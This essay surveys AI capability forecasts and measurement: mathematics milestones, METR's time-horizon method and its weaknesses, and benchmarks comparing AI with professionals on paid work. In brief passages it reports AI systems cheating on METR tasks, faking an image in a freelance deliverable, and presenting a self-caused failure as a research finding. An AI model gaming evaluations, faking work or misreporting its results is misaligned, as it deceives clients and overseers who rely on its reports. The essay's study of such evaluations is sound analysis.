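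The Euler result took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or some 5,000 hours of work, which would take one person two and a half years. A university department could have put in that many hours, so the quality of the model's ideas must have mattered as well as the amount of labor. The Riemann proof depended on a mathematician who chose where to look, so it is weaker evidence than the Navier–Stokes run about what AI can do without expert direction.

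Open problems are also a biased sample of hard problems, because they are the ones left over after mathematicians have solved whatever their methods could reach. A problem that people have failed to solve for a century is hard for people, but AI has different strengths, and some of these problems may not be much harder for it than many that people have solved.

### Whether only the speed was wrong

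One could reply that human skill levels predicted the order of AI progress correctly and that forecasters only misjudged its speed. Much of the evidence supports this. AI did well on school problems, then reached olympiad silver, then gold, then nearly full marks on FrontierMath, and only then began solving famous open problems in bulk. Someone who predicted after the gold medals in July 2025 that AI would next solve research-level problems, and then open ones, would have been right.

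Progress on easier and harder mathematics overlapped, however. o3 solved a quarter of FrontierMath seven months before any system reached olympiad gold within the time limit. This was less of a reversal than it seems, because about a quarter of FrontierMath's problems were at roughly olympiad or undergraduate level. Gemini's gold-medal performance in 2025 also missed one of six problems set for school students, although models were already answering questions that take specialists days.

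The predicted order was more clearly wrong outside mathematics. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for solving the famous problems was later than the date for machines that outperform workers at every task. The problems have been solved, but such machines do not yet exist. A forecaster who treated a Millennium proof as the last sign before general human-level AI would now have to conclude that such AI had arrived. The comparison is limited because the two dates come from separate questions with wide uncertainty and were only three years apart.

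The ladder of human skill levels was a poor guide to the time between milestones. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take more than two decades to prove theorems fit for top journals, and another five years to solve a famous problem. Instead, the Navier–Stokes proof came 14 months after olympiad gold, and the Riemann hypothesis 28 months after olympiad silver. Chess programs, by contrast, took decades to go from beginner to superhuman play. Mathematics therefore offers some support for Yudkowsky's argument that AI could cross the upper part of the human range quickly, although this took more than two years rather than a day and involved large increases in spending.

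A forecaster can therefore use how hard tasks are for humans to guess which mathematical task AI will solve next, but guessing when requires a measured rate of progress, such as the odds on FrontierMath or METR's series on the length of tasks AI can complete, and some idea of how much developers will spend.

### How forecasters explain their errors

Todd gives several reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration. On open problems, he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights than there turned out to be. He says he corrected his approach to trends by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate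 afterward.

The halfway figure was a reasonable hedge when the evidence was ambiguous. Todd's third reason relies more directly on the ladder of human skill. Among people, original research does require more than skill at set problems, and many olympiad medalists never prove an important theorem. Todd expected a similar gap for AI, but it turned out to last only months.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* summarizes the arguments that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for expecting advanced AI to take a long time. Some thought that returns would diminish and the last part would be really hard. Others thought that recent progress was a misleading guide to the longer term, or pointed to the poor record of earlier forecasts, including Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's chess forecast, however, missed by only a year. The first argument was about advanced AI in general,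 but it fits the olympiad forecast well, since a gold medal looked like the last part of school mathematics. The participants also stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Choosing different forecasters would not reliably have produced better forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an earlier series of contests in which forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and other benchmarks, and experts underestimated it even more.

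The errors also don't show that forecasts about AI are generally too slow. AI Forecast Ledger, which grades prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026. Only the olympiad forecast was correct. The other four, including Hinton's on radiologists and a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, set their dates too early. The ledger's focus on the most prominent predictions probably favors bold ones, while the surveys asked ordinary researchers.

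Some forecasters now treat the mathematics results as evidence about AI progress in general. 新智元 reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel cited the 88-hour run in a November 2026 essay and now expects superintelligence by 2030, possibly in 2027. The run is good evidence that models can produce new ideas when they have enough computing power. It is weaker evidence about work that computers can't check, because a company that launches 10,000 attempts at such work still has to find out which succeeded.

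## Human working time as a measure of AI ability

The mathematics forecasts went wrong mostly because forecasters had no measured rate of progress. METR has measured one for software work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon grew from about two seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project considers the time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The rate of growth has held up well under reanalysis, but the horizon of any single model can be wrong by a factor of two or more, and by mid-2026 the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models well.

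### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a particular kind of script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

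The first step is to time people doing the tasks. METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and gave them the same instructions and working environment as the AI. It paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the tasks that take less than a minute.

METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better. People's times differ by multiples, so a few slow attempts would dominate an ordinary average.

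Next, an AI attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits this curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is related to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of a question's difficulty. When t equals h, the probability of success is 1/2 for any β, so h is the 50% time horizon.

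Suppose a model succeeds in 89% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 11% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results, since 1/(1 + 0.125) is 0.89 and 1/(1 + 8) is 0.11. The model's 50% horizon is two hours. The curve reaches 80% at a quarter of that length, so the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Real results don't fit a curve this neatly, so a computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

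Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long people took to do the task. It does not mean that an AI can work unattended for two hours, or that it needs two hours for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up less.

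An AI with a two-hour horizon can also be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if somebody could always recognize a correct solution, repeated attempts would therefore let GPT-5 solve only about two thirds of these tasks, compared with about half in a single attempt.

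METR calls a task long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour tasks don't add up to a 1,000-hour task. An example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

The figure applies only to the kind of work tested. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Even within software, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those without clear feedback, although their performance on messier tasks improved at a similar rate.

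### The people whose times set the scale

METR enlarged its test to 228 tasks in 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task, but 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those. This group includes most of the longer tasks, which largely determine the horizons of the best models.

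In March 2026, METR measured how noisy these numbers are. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's likely true length, and 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. These random errors bias the top of the scale upward, because a task is more likely to be listed as the longest if its time is overestimated. Correcting for the noise reduced the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, but the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

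Failed attempts are a second problem, and they bias the horizons in the opposite direction. In the original study, 286 of 558 human attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded, and METR left out the failures when it calculated task lengths. If METR had counted people's failures as it does AI's, the human 50% horizon would have been about 1.5 hours. One might have expected about eight hours, since people could spend up to that long on a task.

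Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low. The pay scheme rewarded people who made a quick guess or gave up early and moved on to another task, and some people lacked the right expertise. But others presumably failed because the task was hard, and leaving out their attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

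The people METR hired had also never seen the code before, whereas most professionals work on projects they know. METR measured the difference using five real problems from one of its own software projects. The contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the project. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on it and produced a solution that still needed changes.

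The AI models' success rates on these problems were consistent with the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon is therefore best read as two hours of work for a new hire. Someone who knows the project well might do the same work in 7 to 24 minutes, though this estimate comes from a small sample of five problems.

These errors affect the trend much less than they affect the horizon of any one model. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

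A forecaster can also convert such an error into a delay. Experienced maintainers are 5 to 18 times faster, so AI would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to match them, which would take 16 to 29 months at seven months per doubling.

The trend would be wrong if the error in the human times changed with task length. For example, if METR's strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be too low relative to those of older models. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

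### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

On METR's graph, the step from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same size as the step from 30 minutes to five hours, since each multiplies the horizon by ten. The steps represent equal gains in ability only if tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases, which METR's formula assumes.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and the same for every system. The curve rose steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that took people 25 minutes was barely harder for AI than one that took three. An AI that improved from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one had therefore made a much smaller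 advance than one that went from 30 minutes to five hours.

How people spend their time on short tasks may explain part of this. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of the human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Those steps add little difficulty for a model that reads in seconds.

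The flexible curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's formula did, on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same answers. The flat stretch weakens claims about how fast AI improved around 2023 and 2024 but hardly affects the later horizons of several hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

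*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks purely from which models solved them. On METR's tasks, this difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation, and the models' horizons doubled about every six months. This result is consistent with the flat stretch. METR's tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings, and the flat stretch covers only four of them, so a straight line can fit the whole range well and that stretch badly. *BRIDGE* isn't a fully independent check, because it uses METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours.

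Human time is also a poor predictor of AI success on some kinds of task. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which human time and AI success were only weakly correlated. In its January note, METR mentions a set of freelance programming jobs whose price, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, did not predict whether a model could do them. One could still calculate each model's time horizon on such work, but it would mean little.

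The longest task in the set takes 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the relationship continues beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it could become flat or steep again, in which case the same straight line on the graph would represent faster or slower progress in ability.

### Fifty percent, or as often as people succeed

METR uses the same 50% threshold for tasks of every length, but people also succeed less often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay from early 2026, instead proposes measuring the longest task on which a model succeeds at least as often as METR's human participants. It uses METR's fitted curve for human success rates, which includes failures and falls from 50% at 98 minutes to 22% at 16 hours.

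GPT-5 did better than these people on short tasks, but its success rate fell faster as the tasks got longer. The success rates were equal, at about 36%, on tasks of about 4.5 hours. GPT-5's horizon is therefore about 4.5 hours by this measure, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes by METR's.

The choice of measure makes a large difference to the trend. By METR's measure, the horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the period the essay covers, and would reach one month of work in November 2030. By the human-relative measure, it doubled every 1.9 months and would reach a month in December 2026.

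The second trend is so fast because the crossing point depends on how steeply each curve falls. As a model's curve becomes almost as shallow as the human one, the curves cross at longer and longer tasks. Once the model's curve starts higher and is at least as shallow, the model is ahead at every length. Claude Opus 4.5 came so close to this that its horizon by the new measure was 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years. The essay warns against taking that number literally. Both curves are close to zero for such long tasks, so tiny errors in the fit change the result enormously.

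An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the essay fits a hyperbolic one, which does so at a definite date. On that date, AI would match people at every task length. Because METR believes that its participants had too little incentive to finish, the essay also calculates the date for stronger hypothetical participants:

| People's success rate on 16-hour tasks | AI matches people at every length |
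|---|---|
| 22%, from METR's fitted curve | September 2026 |
| 50%, assumed | December 2026 |
| 80%, assumed | April 2027 |

Assuming stronger participants moves the date by less than eight months, but it greatly changes the estimates of what models could do at the time. If people succeeded on half of the 16-hour tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would drop from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly below that of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

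The forecast dates depend heavily on the choice of a hyperbolic curve. A statistical comparison favored it over an exponential by 99 to 1 after the essay excluded GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of doubts about their data, but the result was sensitive to the choice of models. Extending only the trend in how steeply the models' success falls gives a date of about 2029. Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up with METR's actual participants by December 2025, about nine months before the date in the table. Determining whether AI has matched well-motivated people would require new timings of such people on long tasks.

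Each measure suits a different question. A manager deciding whether to hand a task to an AI needs to know how often it will succeed, and METR notes that some tasks require a success rate of 98% or more. Someone forecasting when AI will match people needs to know how often people succeed. If METR's human curve held for month-long tasks, people would complete fewer than 10% of them, so an AI that completed 50% would already exceed human performance.

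### Forecasts from the trend

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of 167 working hours, or one month. At the long-run doubling time, their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If models kept improving at the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025, the date would be 2027 or possibly late 2026. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven models.

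The faster trend was more accurate over the following year. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every 207 days gives a horizon of about five hours in February 2026. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, which gives just over eight hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its set of tasks between the o3 and Opus 4.6 estimates, and its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

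Some people had expected even faster progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, as developers scaled up training that rewards models for solving problems with checkable answers. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

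Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, made the opposite error. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra went slightly higher because progress might have sped up recently. Like Todd's forecasts in mathematics, this compromise between the old trend and a possible new one turned out to be too cautious.

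Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. In March, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 hours in December would require a doubling about every three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* gives the same doubling time for recent models, which is growth of about ten times a year. It also describes two other possibilities, that progress slows markedly in 2026 or 2027 and that models saturate such benchmarks without reaching general human-level AI.

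Cotra's new guess relied on more than the horizon estimate. The test contained 19 software tasks expected to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months but are specified much more precisely than METR's tasks.

Forecasts beyond the measured range depend strongly on the assumed shape of the trend. METR's January note gives the example of the AI Futures Project's model for when an Automated Coder will arrive. Changing only the model's assumption about how quickly successive doublings get easier can move the date from 2028 to 2050. Few disputes over human data make nearly that much difference.

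### Why the series broke off in May 2026

The last model METR added to the original graph, on May 8, 2026, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. On the same day, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

Suitable tasks were already scarce in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025) points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons that year. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar work. METR (2026) warned in its February progress report that even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated.

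When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate its 50% horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The estimate then depends on results from shorter tasks, including the easiest. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

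In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested under the same setup. According to The Decoder, the model's horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The lower figure is below Cotra's January range, and the higher one is more than double the 100 hours Cotra guessed in March. METR did not think the model was far ahead of its rivals. When so few tasks are hard enough to test a model, its measured horizon can depend heavily on the scoring rules.

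Longer tasks are difficult and expensive to write, and Cotra doubts that time horizons make sense for very long ones. A person debugging one failing test for an hour cannot usefully share the work with five others. But a project that would take one person a month can usually be split among several people working at once, and a project of several years almost always can. If this is largely true, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, but that it might work surprisingly well for many software projects. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

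METR resumed the series on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one. It also includes tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

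### Research tasks with an equal time budget

When measuring a time horizon, researchers let people take as long as they need. They could instead give people a fixed number of hours and test whether an AI does better. RE-Bench, a group of tasks that METR includes in its horizon measurements, comes close to this. One task is to repair a partly scrambled language model. Another is to run small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run.

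People had eight hours to get the highest score they could. METR took the average score of those who worked between seven and nine hours as the pass mark, so an AI passes when it does at least as well as an average expert does in a working day. METR published the results of two successive Claude models on the four tasks that the earlier model did not always pass:

| Research task | Claude Opus 4.5 passes | Claude Opus 4.6 passes |
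|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model to chat | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a model to solve contest problems in the Rust language | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting the best settings for a training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a scrambled language model | 50% | 100% |

The two models came out less than three months apart. The earlier one did worse than the average expert in most of its attempts at these tasks, and the later one almost always did better. The experts had access to AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

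METR gave the models their own allowance of computation and time, so the comparison did not hold them to the eight-hour limit that people had. The pass mark is the average result, so the best experts may still be ahead. People also had only one time budget, so the results can't show whether they would overtake the AI if they had a week.

The tasks also suit AI because each produces a number that the model can repeatedly try to improve, and their descriptions are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the models on them. When METR excluded the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed these few research tasks.

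Results were very different on tasks where success is hard to score. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of METR's own work, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that training by trial and error has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to decisions such as which line of research to pursue. Forecasting when AI will take over whole research projects therefore requires a separate trend for this kind of judgment, and no task in METR's graph from 2019 to May 2026 measures it.

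## From expert-level test scores to paid work

Paid work rarely comes with a score like those in METR's research tasks. A client or manager judges the result as a whole and may reject it for a fault that no exam covers. Researchers have compared AI with professionals on such work since 2023, and the results have varied widely. In one October 2025 comparison, AI's work was rated at least equal to the professional's on nearly half the tasks. In another from the same month, it was judged acceptable on one project in 40.

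### The consultant experiment

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues ran the 2023 experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier" with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting.

About half of the consultants did 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as proposing new products and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher. Scores rose 43% for consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task and 17% for the others.

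The remaining consultants did one task, which the researchers had chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. They had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84% got it right. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly.

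GPT-4's exam results, published six months earlier, did not predict this difference. Neither did how hard people found the tasks, as *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out. The researchers chose the last task to make the model fail, so it shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The loss also came from how people used GPT-4, since consultants who trusted it less might have caught the error.

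### Nearly half the tasks, or one project in 40

To estimate how often AI matches professionals, researchers need a broad sample of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) drew tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task took an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the AI's and the professional's unlabeled results against each other. On 220 tasks, they rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's results as good as or better than the professional's.

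Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on whole freelance projects. They bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on the job site Upwork, and kept 240 projects, including product designs, animated videos, floor plans and games. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. There were 40 judges, according to Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. The best agent, Manus, did acceptable work on six projects, or 2.5%.

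The choice of work explains part of the gap between the two results. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included much more design, audio and video than earlier tests, which focused on software, research and writing, where models were already fairly strong. Manus's six successes were also relatively cheap projects, worth $1,720 together, or about 1.2% of the value of all the work.

The judging differed too. GDPval's experts didn't know which result came from a person, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The Remote Labor Index judges knew which files were the freelancer's, so prejudice against AI could have lowered the AI's score. Two experts agreed on 71% of GDPval comparisons, while agreement on the Remote Labor Index was above 94%. The higher figure is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would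 both reject nearly everything and so agree about 95% of the time.

Both tests also left out some of the work done in the original jobs. GDPval's prompts included all the context, and its tasks didn't depend on talking to other people or on knowledge nobody has written down. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who had finished the project supplied the brief, and the researchers excluded projects that required talking to the client. In real jobs, finding out what the client wants can take a lot of effort.

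The Remote Labor Index, on the other hand, set an unusually high human standard. A professional had successfully completed every project, so the human pass rate was 100% by construction. Freelancers hired at random would sometimes miss deadlines or disappoint the client, so an AI could match them with a score well below 100%.

### How one fault can sink a project

In GDPval, AI work with a serious flaw can still beat a professional's work that has other weaknesses. In the Remote Labor Index, one such flaw is usually enough to fail. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, examined hundreds of failed submissions and judged 45.6% to be below professional quality. It found that 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with problems such as videos that broke off early and empty folders.

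Suppose a project has 20 parts and the client accepts it only if all of them are right. An AI that gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes 12% of these projects. At 95% per part it completes 36%, and at 98% it completes 67%. A modest improvement in accuracy on each part can therefore greatly raise the share of projects completed.

The share rose quickly. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% (99 of the 240 projects) for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

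| Best results over time | Automation rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 0.026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 0.043 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 0.091 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.70 |

The odds grew about sevenfold in the first eight months. Extending that growth to November would have given a forecast of about 36%, close to the actual figure. Jones's article had opened by suggesting that AI couldn't replace people at work "if it tried," and a reader who took the first result as a sign that AI was nowhere near doing paid work would have been badly wrong within 13 months.

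Mazeika and colleagues foresaw that a pass rate near zero would hide progress, so they also had judges compare AI systems with one another and computed Elo ratings, with the human standard fixed at 1,000. By the Elo formula, a 2.5% pass rate corresponds to a rating of about 360, and a 41.3% pass rate to about 940.

Some of the rise since October 2025 came from better test conditions rather than better models. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 to $150. It also added a second agent that criticized the first one's work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. These conditions are closer to how a company would use the models.

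The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge. It tuned the AI judge to match the human verdicts on earlier models, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3%. The AI judge then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 17.9%, although the human judges had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it can help compare models but not measure how close they are to professionals.

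Success rates on these projects were flat or rose slightly with the freelancer's hours, so forecasters have no good reason to apply METR's time horizons to freelance work in general. Models finished some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music or test a real-time game, tasks a professional can do quickly.

### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

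Epoch AI tests models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In a first trial in February 2026, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents a set of tasks from Ho's own job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents failed all of them and that Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

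Epoch then tested more kinds of work and scored each result on the criteria it would use to judge an employee. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of these criteria on average. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, were also close, at 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

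In November the index predicted performance on Epoch's own work less well. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

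An AI that scores 82% may be unable to do 82% of the job, because the points it missed may be the difficult ones. In one experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who made the same mistake might have earned most of the other points, but Epoch could not have published the result.

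Epoch's scores can also understate progress. When Fable 5.1 could make basic charts on the first attempt most of the time, Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated the work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails, and the average score may stay below 100% while more of the staff's work moves to AI.

Models rank differently when the tasks are chosen differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, although it was weak at software engineering. They chose fields where advanced AI is most valuable and criticize GDPval for choosing its occupations by their share of the economy. Their sample suits forecasts of how the best models will improve in those fields, while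 GDPval's is better for estimating how much of the economy's office work AI could do.

### Research judgment

Epoch's models did poorly at research. According to Hong, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Yet *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that the best model beat human experts at designing experiments and learning from the results.

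The test had eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. This kept coding skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics chip, and at least two experts attempted each problem under the same limits, without using AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison.

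Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for each expert attempt. The interval is wide because the multipliers for different problems often varied by a factor of ten or more, which is a sign that the model's ability is uneven across problems.

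TasteVal gives every participant a chosen problem and a score to improve, while Epoch's researchers have to decide what is worth studying and which results matter. That difference probably explains most of the disagreement. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance because there were only four problems. The experts also had not done the harder version, so 0.54 understates how well the model would compare with them.

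Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is weak evidence that the models lack the experts' creativity. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

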